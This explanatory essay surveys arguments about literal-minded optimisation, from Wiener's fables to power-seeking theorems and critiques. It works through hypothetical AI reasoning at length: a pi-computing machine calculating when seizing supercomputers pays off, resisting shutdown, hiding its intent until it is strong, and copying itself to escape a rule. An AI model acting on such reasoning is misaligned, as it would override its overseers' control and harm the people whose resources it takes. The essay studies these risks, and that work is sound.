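# Literal-minded optimisation: how harmless goals such as computing pi or raising well-being become dangerous when pursued to the extreme

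## Goals, maximisers and the strength of optimisation

Literal-minded optimisation is a failure in which an AI system competently pursues the goal its designers wrote down, but does damage because that goal left out something they cared about. The usual examples start from goals nobody would think to forbid, such as computing digits of pi on a desktop computer or raising human well-being. The worry is that a more capable program with the same goal might seize other people's computers to compute more digits, or rewire people's brains to raise their well-being. People have argued over this since about 1950, at first with fables, then with theorems, and lately with records of what working AI systems did.

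An objective, or goal, is the quantity or condition by which a system ranks outcomes. Route-planning software, for example, might rank routes by driving time. A maximiser is a system that picks the available action with the highest expected score on its objective. The expected score is the average over possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. Maximisers are an idealisation, since hardly any real program considers every action open to it. Researchers disagree about how closely modern AI systems resemble maximisers.

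A literal-minded system acts on the objective as stated and gives no weight to what its author meant but left out. It could accurately model its author's wishes and still rank outcomes by the stated objective alone.

Goals also differ in whether they ever finish. Finding the first hundred digits of pi is a closed-ended goal, with a clear end point. Finding as many digits as possible is open-ended: there is always another digit. And some goals serve only as steps towards others. For a program computing pi, extra processors are an instrumental goal, something sought only because it helps to achieve another goal, and so is staying switched on. (How many different goals share those particular steps is a question with its own theorems.)

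### Wiener's fables and Samuel's reply

The fables came from Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He often returned to "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A dried paw grants its owner three wishes, and a father asks it for £200. Soon afterwards, machinery kills his son at the factory where he works, and the company, admitting no responsibility, offers the family £200. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, Wiener was already using the story in 1949, in an essay that The New York Times requested but never printed.

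Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in Science, brought the idea to a scientific audience with two examples that are closer to engineering and in which nothing malfunctions. In the first, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The second is a machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody can train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country.

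Speed matters more in Wiener's argument than later retellings suggest. People mostly get what they want by watching how things are going and correcting course. They can't do this with a machine that acts faster than they can follow, and Wiener warned that everything then depends on whether "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want. The danger therefore requires both an incomplete purpose and an inability to step in. The sorcerer's apprentice faces both when he sets a broom to fetching water and cannot remember the words that stop it.

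Wiener returns to the monkey's paw in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), remarking that the magic of automation is likely to be as literal-minded as the magic in the stories. Wiener thought that partial and inadequate ideas of human purpose had done little harm in the past because people lacked the technical means to act on them fully: "human impotence has hitherto shielded us from the full destructive impact of human folly". This is an early statement of the idea that badly stated goals have been harmless because of people's weakness rather than their good sense. Wiener also doubted that failsafe devices would be enough, since an engineer can build one only against a danger somebody has already recognised.

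Part of Wiener's evidence that machines could outperform their makers was that checkers programs beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a famous checkers program, published a rebuttal in *Science* in September 1960. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

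Samuel's principle is a good answer to the fear of machines with wills of their own, but a much weaker answer to the bottle factory. The owner's instruction was "make as many bottles as possible", and the factory made too many, which the principle describes rather well. Samuel's subsidiary intentions are also very close to what people now call instrumental goals. He made a better argument in the same passage, that a machine can do none of these things until someone has instructed it how to proceed. If programmers spell out every step, they can at least inspect the steps. That protection weakens as machines learn methods that nobody wrote down.

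Two decades later, Samuel's *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) concluded that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. That seems fair for the years up to 1981. But Wiener's warning applied to powerful machines, and the machines of 1981 were weak, so their good behaviour is little evidence for or against it.

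### Why a clever machine might keep a silly goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (a goal a system pursues for its own sake). Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. The thesis is the usual answer to the objection that a machine clever enough to take over the world's computers would realise that digits of pi are not worth it. There are small exceptions: a very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, though Bostrom does not rely on Hume. Even if moral truths exist and motivate whoever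 fully grasps them, a system might plan superbly yet lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The thesis establishes only that a highly intelligent system devoted to computing pi is logically possible, not how likely a given way of building AI is to produce one, so the argument for danger needs other support. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent system a goal of one's choosing may not be easy in practice.

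### Counting strength in bits

The somewhere else is strength of optimisation: how far a system can push the world towards outcomes that score high on its objective. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on it. List all the possible outcomes, rank them by the system's objective, and count how many are at least as good as the one the system reached. Then

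strength in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes).

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes. A system that reaches the best one has hit a target of 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits of optimisation. Reaching the second best gives 2 in 1,024, or 9 bits, and reaching the worst gives zero. Each extra bit halves the size of the target. The measure uses a logarithm because the raw odds soon become unwieldy. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Outcomes are ranked by the system's own objective, so a system could score 40 bits while making the world worse in everyone else's view.

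Commenters on the original post raised some of the measure's problems. One complained that the number depends mainly on the size of the space of outcomes and ignores how many attempts the system needed. Another imagined two landscapes of equal size, one with a single hill and one with many. Finding the top of the first and the highest peak of the second could earn the same score, though the second looks much harder. Yudkowsky answered that this concerns effort, a separate quantity. He had conceded in the post itself that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems. On a later forum page, *How to measure optimisation power*, a commenter called the proposal "of little practical use" and preferred tests that score an AI's performance across many tasks. The question was still open in 2023, when mattmacdermott's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* compared several candidates and asked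 whether optimisation might one day have a standard unit, as information has had since Claude Shannon's work. Bits help in comparing two systems in the same small, fully described world, but they can't be expected to give a trustworthy figure for a commercial chatbot.

### What happens to everything the goal leaves out

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained how strong optimisation can cause harm. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimising something that depends on only some of the variables in the world "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result.

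For example, suppose a factory and a town each receive 50 of 100 available units of water. The objective covers only the factory's output, which rises with every unit of water. A weak optimiser can redirect only 5 units, which gives the factory 55 and leaves the town with 45, enough to live on. A strong one redirects all 50, and the town cannot survive without water. If every whole-number split from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the weak optimiser's result measures about 1.1 bits, barely above the 1.0 of the original even split, and the strong optimiser's measures about 6.7. Both optimisers have the same objective, and neither aims to help or harm the town.

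In this example, the strong optimiser harms the town only because the town needs the water the factory uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled this kind of competition mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so past some point increasing one attribute reduces another. The machine's objective covers only some of these attributes. They proved that if the optimisation settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

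Their worked case is a system that recommends content to users, with four things to care about: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four. The resource limit is that their squares may add up to no more than 100. The designers can measure the first two and so put only those in the objective. Filling in round starting numbers, and letting nothing fall below zero, gives this:

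| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score on the objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Finish | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective's score rises throughout. True value rises with it at first, peaks at the highest total the resource limit allows, and then falls below its starting point. Someone who stopped watching partway would have called the project a success. Such a goal is much harder to deal with than one that is bad from the start, because the early evidence is all favourable.

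Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that an attribute can fall to its minimum without causing disaster. Their proof that harm eventually follows requires two further conditions. Moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or unacceptable, and at least one neglected attribute must be able to fall low enough to cause harm. They also show that if the machine can keep every attribute missing from its objective at its original level, gains on the objective become real gains. But the designers would then need the machine to protect a long list of things that they never managed to write down.

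An objective with an ordinary target value can still lead a true maximiser to extremes. The forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* discusses Russell's remark on this point, and agrees that the danger is less obvious when a variable only has to take a usual value. But suppose an objective scores a variable v by −(v − 15)², so that 15 is ideal. The expected score is minus the squared distance between the average and 15, minus the variance. Once the average is right, the maximiser can improve its score only by reducing the variance, and in an uncertain world that means taking more control over whatever makes v vary.

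In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study objectives that score only outcomes, not how the system brings them about. They compare two robots. The first is controlled by an untrained network, so it falls over and lies there, useless and safe. The second is superintelligent and maximises a randomly generated objective. It would rearrange the world into whatever scores highest, which probably looks nothing like the world people live in. They write that catastrophe arises "from competence, rather than incompetence". They then prove a lower limit on how much information about human preferences an objective must contain before a fully capable maximiser can safely pursue it. (They measure this information in bits, but Yudkowsky's bits measure something different.) The limit is roughly the information needed to specify one safe outcome, multiplied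 by the number of safe outcomes the designers must list so that at least one turns out to be achievable. For an AI managing an electricity grid's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

The main theorem reaches this discouraging conclusion by assuming that the value of each outcome is independent of every other, so a machine that learns people dislike one blackout learns nothing about whether they would dislike the next. Human preferences are clearly more regular than that. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and extend the proof to clusters of similar outcomes that share a value, but the list stays long only if outcomes in the same cluster tend to be achievable or out of reach together. The answer therefore depends largely on how well a trained system generalises from the preferences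 it has seen, which they mostly leave to future work.

Their other theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. They add a parameter for optimisation pressure, which sets how far the system may stray from a harmless default to raise its score. However little information the objective can contain, some objective and some setting of this parameter do better than the default. The theorem proves that a good setting exists but doesn't show how to find it. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once it becomes a target, is an older and looser name for what happens when the pressure is too high.

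The danger lies partly in the goal and partly in how strongly a system optimises for it. The short forum post *Optimization & AI Risk* blames strength. In its example, someone asks a superintelligent genie for safety, and the genie locks them in a white room with soft walls. A footnote concedes that the wish may simply have been a bad one. Strong optimisation would be welcome if the objective were complete, and a weak machine can pursue a terrible objective for years without anyone noticing. Since nobody knows how to write a complete objective, the strength of optimisation is what changes from year to year.

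The claim to test is that, for a fixed and incomplete objective, the danger grows with the strength of optimisation, even without bad intent from the machine or its makers. The recommendation example already shows that the claim needs one amendment, because some optimisation did good before more of it did harm. In the limiting case, which one might call maximal potency, a system pursues its goal by every physically possible means. No machine is anywhere near this, but most of the famous thought experiments assume it. In them, human impotence no longer shields us, as Wiener said it had in the past, and even computing more digits of pi competes with every other use of matter and energy.

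## Computing as many digits of pi as possible

Computing digits of pi seems about as harmless as a goal can be. The digits never run out, a short program can produce them, and having more of them hurts nobody. Bostrom used the example in *The Superintelligent Will* to show how little an artificial mind need have in common with a human one. He wrote that one can easily imagine an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate decimal places of pi indefinitely. He thought such an AI would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Nobody can define kindness as exactly as a programmer can define the next digit of pi.

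The example appeared again two years later in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014), which compares it with "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Bostrom judged that coherent extrapolated volition might well turn out fine as a goal but is far beyond anyone's ability to code. He thought the pi goal relatively easy to code, but unlikely to give a safe superintelligence. As a middle option, he proposes a "porous" value, which is satisfied by some small thing across vast regions of space, such as a particular data file in each. The AI could not supply the distant files itself, so it might bargain with any alien AIs out there, giving them some influence over what it does here. Bostrom hopes that some of them would have values people like, though this is a long shot (hence "Hail Mary").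 A machine maximising digits of pi can find a use for all the matter in a region, whereas a porous value leaves nearly all of it free for other purposes.

### From a trillion digits to taking over the world

The fullest account of how a pi machine becomes dangerous is in Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for general readers loosely adapted from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Alexander calls the example deliberately extreme. A superintelligence has a year to compute as many digits of pi as it can, and its own hardware can produce a trillion. It could instead spend a month working out how to take control of TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the world's fastest and that he assumes is 200 times faster than the machine's own hardware. The chance to produce 200 trillion digits would be worth the lost time and some risk of failure. By the same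 reasoning, it would do better still with control of every computer in the world, and even better with control of human civilisation, which could build more computers.

Alexander gives the payoffs but doesn't calculate how much risk they justify. Suppose the machine computes nothing during the month it spends on the takeover. Success then leaves 11 months at 200 times the old speed, which gives 11 × 200 ÷ 12, or about 183 trillion digits. (Alexander's 200 trillion leaves out the lost month.) Failure might cost only that month, in which case the machine still finishes the year with 11/12 of a trillion. If p is the chance of success, the attempt beats staying put when

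183.3p + 0.917(1 − p) > 1,

which means p above about 0.046%, or 1 in 2,189. If failure instead leads the operators to shut the machine down before it has produced anything, the condition is 183.3p > 1, and p has to exceed about 0.55%, or 1 in 183.

Those thresholds are low. The table shows what a maximiser does as its chance of success rises. Staying put is always worth one trillion digits.

| Chance of gaining the supercomputer | Expected digits if failure costs only the month | Expected digits if failure means shutdown | What the maximiser does |
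|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.93 trillion | 0.02 trillion | Computes quietly |
| 0.1% | 1.10 trillion | 0.18 trillion | Tries only if failure is cheap |
| 1% | 2.74 trillion | 1.83 trillion | Tries |
| 50% | 92.1 trillion | 91.7 trillion | Tries |

The machine has the same goal in every row and no attitude towards people. Only its ability changes. The threat of shutdown deters it only in a narrow band, between about 0.046% and 0.55%. By the bottom row, the threat lowers the expected total by half a percent.

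Having a supercomputer to lose makes the machine only slightly more cautious. Suppose it now has the 200-fold speed and 11 months left, and could spend another month trying for a further 200-fold gain. The break-even chances are 0.050% and 0.55%, almost the same as before, because they depend on the ratio between the prize and what the machine already has. By Alexander's argument, the machine would therefore keep going until no available step offered a large enough multiple at good enough odds, and a whole planet's computers are a large multiple of one supercomputer.

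The one-year deadline gives little protection either. A machine certain of success could prepare for 363 days and still compute more digits than if it had started at once, since at 200 times the speed it needs under two days to compute its trillion digits.

### Switching it off, and testing it while it is weak

Alexander argues that a machine built to compute pi would resist being turned off once it started misbehaving. It expects 200 trillion digits from its present plan but none if someone switches it off or gives it a different job, so it will work to prevent both. Nobody has to program in a wish to survive, because the goal of computing digits is enough.

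The weak machine has this reason too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its operators will shut it down at the start of the year. Removing that risk would be worth up to 10% of its time, or about five weeks of computing, whether it computes one trillion digits a year or 200 trillion. But the weak machine has no way to remove the risk. Alexander also accepts that a safely contained superintelligence can't do much to resist reprogramming, though he doubts that anyone could contain one for long.

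Bostrom adds that because software can copy itself, a program may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something with the same final goal keeps running. A pi machine might therefore not resist being switched off if it had a duplicate running elsewhere. An operator who tested the off switch and found that it worked could not conclude that the machine would also allow shutdown if it had no duplicate.

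Testing also has a more general problem. Alexander imagines a human-level AI that expects to become superintelligent later. If it grabs computers now, it will probably fail, and its handlers will reprogram it. If it calculates quietly and reassures them, they may let it become powerful enough to succeed. In the one-year example, an attempt today with a 1% chance of success, and shutdown on failure, yields an expected 1.83 trillion digits. Suppose the machine instead waits six months, computing half a trillion digits in the meantime, and its chance rises to 50%. It then spends a month on the attempt and, if it succeeds, has five months at the higher speed. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 83.3, or about 42 trillion digits, 23 times as many as from an immediate attempt.

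But a weak machine can also behave well without pretending. In the top row of the table, computing quietly is its best available action, and an honest machine would say so. Alexander makes the same point about a human-level AI told to cure cancer, which becomes a researcher because it has no better option. Its good conduct might mean that its programmers got the goal right, that it will change course when it gets stronger, or that it is deceiving them. Only the last involves a lie that testers could hope to catch. To identify a machine that would change course later, testers need to know what it would do with options it doesn't yet have, and they can't learn that by watching it work.

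### How people actually compute pi

In November 2016, the year Alexander wrote, Peter Trueb finished computing 22.4 trillion digits of pi after 105 days, according to Numberworld's *Records Set by y-cruncher*, a list kept by the makers of the program that record-setters use. Alexander's figure of a trillion digits for a superintelligence's year of work was therefore modest even then. The record passed his 200 trillion on 20 May 2024, when a team from the technology site StorageReview finished computing 202.1 trillion digits. The computation took 104 days on a computer with two Intel processors and 1.6 petabytes (1.6 million gigabytes) of storage.

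StorageReview holds the current record of 314 trillion digits, which Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) confirmed in June. StorageReview says it used a single Dell server with two 192-core AMD processors and forty solid-state drives, which ran for 110 days, from 31 July to 18 November 2025. The server used 4,305 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost about $517 at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, and drew 1,600 watts on average, roughly as much as a hair dryer. The previous record, 300 trillion digits by Linus Media Group and the storage company Kioxia, took about 225 days and an estimated 33,600 kilowatt-hours.

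None of this refutes Alexander, whose numbers were meant to illustrate a choice, not to forecast anything. A maximiser that owned the record-breaking server would face the same calculation with larger totals, and the break-even chances would be just as low. But Alexander treats speed as the only limit on the number of digits, and the records suggest that storage matters at least as much at this scale. At its peak, the 314-trillion-digit run used about 1.6 petabytes of disk, or some 5 bytes per digit. At that rate, 183 trillion digits would need nearly a petabyte of working space, however fast the processor. A machine built to maximise digits would therefore have to acquire disks as well as supercomputers, and would be hardly less dangerous for it.

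The record-setters are also the nearest thing to real pi maximisers, and they are reassuring because they have many other goals, which Alexander's machine lacks. StorageReview's team wrote that it "couldn't idly stand by" while somebody else held the record, but it also cared about the power bill, keeping the system simple, and showing off a server that other people might buy. It picked a target that began with the digits 314 and stopped when it got there.

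### Would anything that clever care about pi?

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and then chairman of the company Novamente, thought the example implausible. His exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit studying AI safety, appeared as *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012). Goertzel was willing to grant that any level of intelligence could in principle go with any goal, but he did not think this mattered. In practice, he argued, intelligence and goals depend on each other in subtle ways, which makes some goals much more likely than others at a given level of intelligence. He pointed out that Bostrom offered no evidence for calling a pi-obsessed superintelligence "technically easier" to build than a benevolent one, and argued that calculating pi is a simple operation that may not need superintelligence. If someone did build such a superintelligence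 and connect it to the real world, he expected its goal to be subverted and replaced with a "less idiotic" one.

Muehlhauser replied that he couldn't see why a system would decide its goal was stupid and then change it, since changing a goal is a poor way to achieve it. He suggested talking about strength of optimisation instead of "intelligence". Goertzel wasn't persuaded, and said that describing a superhuman mind as an optimiser is like a dog describing a human as an "eating and mating power", which is accurate up to a point but leaves out most of what humans do. The analogy is a fair warning about how far anyone can predict such a mind, but it doesn't identify a process that would replace the goal, which is what Muehlhauser had asked for.

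Readers of the dialogue suggested a few things that might stop such a machine. Its makers might shut it down and build a more useful one, or a government might step in. One commenter argued that silly goals don't attract funding, so projects that pursue them will lose out to projects that provide useful services. This seems to be the best version of Goertzel's point, but it depends on which machines people build, not on a machine recognising that its goal is mistaken. It is also less reassuring than it first appears, because the same commenter thought the world might instead end up full of money, extraordinary stock prices or high national security, which people do fund but which leave out much of what they value.

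Another reader disputed the premise that pi is too dull for a great mind, arguing that people happily spend their lives finding faster algorithms, proving theorems about its digits and building special computers, and that each of these pursuits draws in further sciences. The 2025 record supports this, at least for engineering. StorageReview used liquid cooling, a different operating system and a storage layout designed around the program, which together cut the energy per digit to about an eighth of the estimated figure for the previous record-holders. Computing pi is a simple operation, but ingenuity can keep increasing the number of digits almost without limit. Still, a third reader was right that human interest in pi is irrelevant, since the machine's conduct depends on its own goal and not on whether people would find that goal worthwhile.

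*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) agrees with Muehlhauser and warns designers that beneficial goals won't emerge automatically as a system gets smarter. Alexander illustrates this with people who know that evolution gave them a sex drive so that they would reproduce, but use contraception anyway. Understanding where a goal came from, or what it was for, doesn't oblige anyone to adopt its original purpose.

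Bostrom describes some cases in which changing its goals would make sense even to the machine. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify that it had done so, in order to be trusted in a deal. Or it might discard part of a complicated goal that takes too much memory to store. Saving memory is hardly a reason to change the goal of computing pi, which is already very compact. Gaining trust might be a reason if the machine needed partners, but it would still have the goal of computing pi, and it would have less reason to make the change if it could become able to take what it needed.

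*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises an objection related to Goertzel's, starting from how people now build AI. It argues that an obsession with a single goal would confine a system to a very small niche, whereas holding many values keeps an intelligence adaptable in an unpredictable world. It adds that the countless values implicit in texts can't be reduced to one function to maximise. The claim about niches looks weak, because having one final goal doesn't limit the skills that serve it. A pi machine would have to master chip design, energy and negotiation if these brought more digits. The claim about texts is stronger. Bostrom's remark that pi is the easier goal to build in made sense when people pictured programmers writing an AI's goals as code. But a language model gets its dispositions from an enormous amount of human writing and from further training, and there is no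 obvious way to give one the sole goal of computing pi. Goertzel was probably right that nobody will build a pi machine, but he gave much less reason to think that a machine accidentally built with some other incomplete goal would correct itself.

### What the argument needs

Alexander calls the goal potentially dangerous only in a system without an understanding of human instincts and "counterbalancing considerations". The result of the calculations above depends heavily on that condition, because they value only digits and value every digit equally, so a second trillion is worth as much as the first. A machine that valued each doubling of its total equally would need a 1.6% chance of success before it risked the month, about 36 times the original figure, and would never accept a gamble that might leave it with no digits.

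The calculation also ignores side effects. Suppose the designers subtract 10 trillion digits from the machine's score for any attempt to take over someone else's computer. If failure means shutdown, the break-even chance of success rises from 0.55% to 6%, which is a real improvement. But the penalty is fixed, so a large enough gain in digits would still outweigh it. Alexander doubts that a flat prohibition would work better if it isn't part of the machine's goal. In his cancer example, a machine forbidden to kill anyone reprograms itself to remove the rule, and when the designers forbid that too, it installs a copy of itself without the rule on another computer. He may be too pessimistic about rules in general, but he is surely right that a rule the machine has no reason to care about is just another obstacle to computing more digits.

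Whether the system attempts a takeover also depends on how far ahead it plans. The takeover produces no digits in its first month, while ordinary work would have produced about 83 billion. A system that chose its actions by counting only the coming month's digits would never attempt the takeover, however good its odds, and would have no reason to wait until it was stronger.

Finally, the machine needs some way of getting hold of the computers. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) discusses a similar case, an AI told to make paperclips. When first switched on, this AI has no special means of getting other people's resources. It has to learn how, by trade or by force, just as it has to learn to make paperclips, and the learning itself uses up resources. The paper nonetheless concludes that the AI would choose as much power as it could get. In the pi example, Alexander's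 month represents what the learning uses up. Since even 363 days of preparation could be worthwhile, the need to learn is a smaller safeguard than a low chance of success. The program that set the 314-trillion record had no chance of success, because it could not choose to take over another computer, and people supplied the extra disks when a bigger run needed them.

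## Do most goals, pursued well enough, call for more resources?

The pi machine tried to get a supercomputer because more computing power would let it calculate more digits, but hardly any of that reasoning depends on pi. A machine built to prove theorems could use the same supercomputer, and shutdown would interrupt its work just as badly. If most goals are like this, choosing one that sounds harmless gives little protection.

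In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that most goals, pursued well enough, do call for more resources. By "drives" he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and his favourite example was a chess robot. He explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, that the robot would look for ways to improve itself, because a better algorithm would help in every later game. A botched change could also alter its goal in every later game, so it would work out exactly what its goal was and protect it. It would resist shutdown, because it couldn't play chess while switched off. It would also gather space, time, matter and energy, which help with almost any goal, without caring whom it hurt. Omohundro compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

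He also argued that such a system would come to resemble a maximiser. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up anywhere better. A self-improving machine would look for flaws like this in itself and remove them. By a theorem from economics, an agent without such flaws behaves as if it maximises the expected score on some objective. Bostrom made a related point about inconsistent beliefs, which suggests that the pressure to remove these flaws is weaker. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit its inconsistent beliefs loses little by keeping them, and saves the effort of fixing them.

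Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the argument about shutdown, while some people at his lectures had stood up, red-faced, to object. The objectors had a point about the chess programs of the day. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from a project at Utrecht University, criticises treating existing AIs as goal-seekers of this kind. An ordinary chess program searches only through board positions, which don't include its plug, so getting better at chess won't lead it to protect the plug. Omohundro's argument requires a system that can represent its own plug and act to protect it, and he was too quick to extend the argument to every system discussed at the conference, even on the condition that they first become powerful enough.

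### Bostrom's version

Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that "several instrumental values can be identified which are convergent" in the sense that attaining them would make an agent more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and nobody has an urge to file a tax return, even though filing one helps people with many of their goals.

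His candidates are survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Each has exceptions. For example, a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini point out that resources are little use to a system whose goal is to do nothing. They also warn that a system may pursue some of these goals but not others. It might, for instance, avoid improving itself if it couldn't control the goals of its improved successor.

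The case is strongest for resources, though even this depends heavily on the situation. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose goals concern only its home planet. It could still use matter from elsewhere to build computers for better planning, or defences around the planet. Once it can build a spacecraft that copies itself, a single launch could bring in the resources of many star systems, so even a marginal benefit would justify the launch. But a system without that technology may gain too little from expansion to justify the effort, and one with equally powerful rivals may find that they have already taken everything within reach. The incentive to acquire unlimited resources is therefore greatest for a system that is already far ahead of everyone else.

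### A hub with three doors

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to make the vague phrase "a wide range of final goals" exact. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible. They asked which actions are optimal for most of the ways rewards could be assigned to the states.

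In a toy example, an agent chooses once between two actions. One shuts it down for good. The other takes it to a hub with three doors, each leading to a different state where it then stays. There are four possible end states, and the agent is patient enough that only the end state matters. If the value of each end state is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each is the best with probability 1/4, so the best lies beyond the hub with probability 3/4. The agent usually goes to the hub because three of the four end states lie beyond it, even though nothing in the setup makes it value survival.

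The argument also works without the random draw. Any four different values, say 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, and a state beyond the hub gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved a more general result, which depends on a symmetry between sets of futures. Suppose the futures open to an agent after one action include a copy of those open to it after another, with the states relabelled. Then, under some conditions on how the states connect, at least as many rearrangements of any set of rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli strengthened the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), proving that at least three-quarters of the rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown in the original paper's small example. They suggested that in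 Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die at once.

In this work, "power" means roughly how well an agent in a given state could do from then on, averaged over many possible goals. If the four values are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw, and the hub has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws. In much the same sense, someone with savings has more power than someone without, as does someone who hasn't yet chosen a career compared with someone who has.

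The agent's patience matters too. Suppose the hub also has a random value, all values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent weights each step's reward γ times as heavily as the one before. The chance that the hub is the better choice is then 1/2 + γ/4, which falls to 1/2 for an agent that looks only one step ahead (γ = 0). Similarly, a pi machine that counted only the coming month's digits had no reason to attempt a takeover.

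### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem concerns keeping options open, with avoiding shutdown as the main application. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, prove a modest result that bears more directly on resources. If adding options takes nothing off an agent's score and leaves its old options unchanged, the best expected score it can attain never goes down. But acquiring real resources takes time and may provoke people. In the toy case with values 10, 6, 3 and 1, suppose reaching the hub takes 5 points off the score. Going there then beats shutdown only when shutdown has the 3 or the 1, which happens in 12 of the 24 arrangements, down from 18. A larger deduction could remove the tendency altogether.

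The theorem also describes optimal behaviour, which no trained system achieves in a complicated world. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, treats optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for "highly intelligent agents" and takes up learned policies in a later chapter. By 2024 Turner still considered the technical explanations correct, but no longer endorsed the speculation he had built on them, including a suggestion that the same reasoning explained why deceptive AI would be common. He also came to think it a mistake to treat a reward function as a system's goal. In training, a reward is a signal that adjusts the system, which may end up pursuing something else. Counting the reward functions that favour survival therefore doesn't show how many trained systems would try to survive.

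### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised these arguments in detail, first in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). The current version, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, June 2026), addresses a broader set of arguments. It separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third supports a forecast of catastrophe, and it is much harder to establish. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

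The usual informal argument for the last claim is that AI systems will have the wrong goals. Thorstad agrees that some error is likely, but notes that a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would also have a wrong goal without being dangerous. He doubts that errors will grow as large as the claim requires, because language models understand instructions much better than the simple programs in the standard examples. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model understood the problem, but much weaker evidence of what a system would do with real tools and a long task. The records of deployed agents are a better guide to that.

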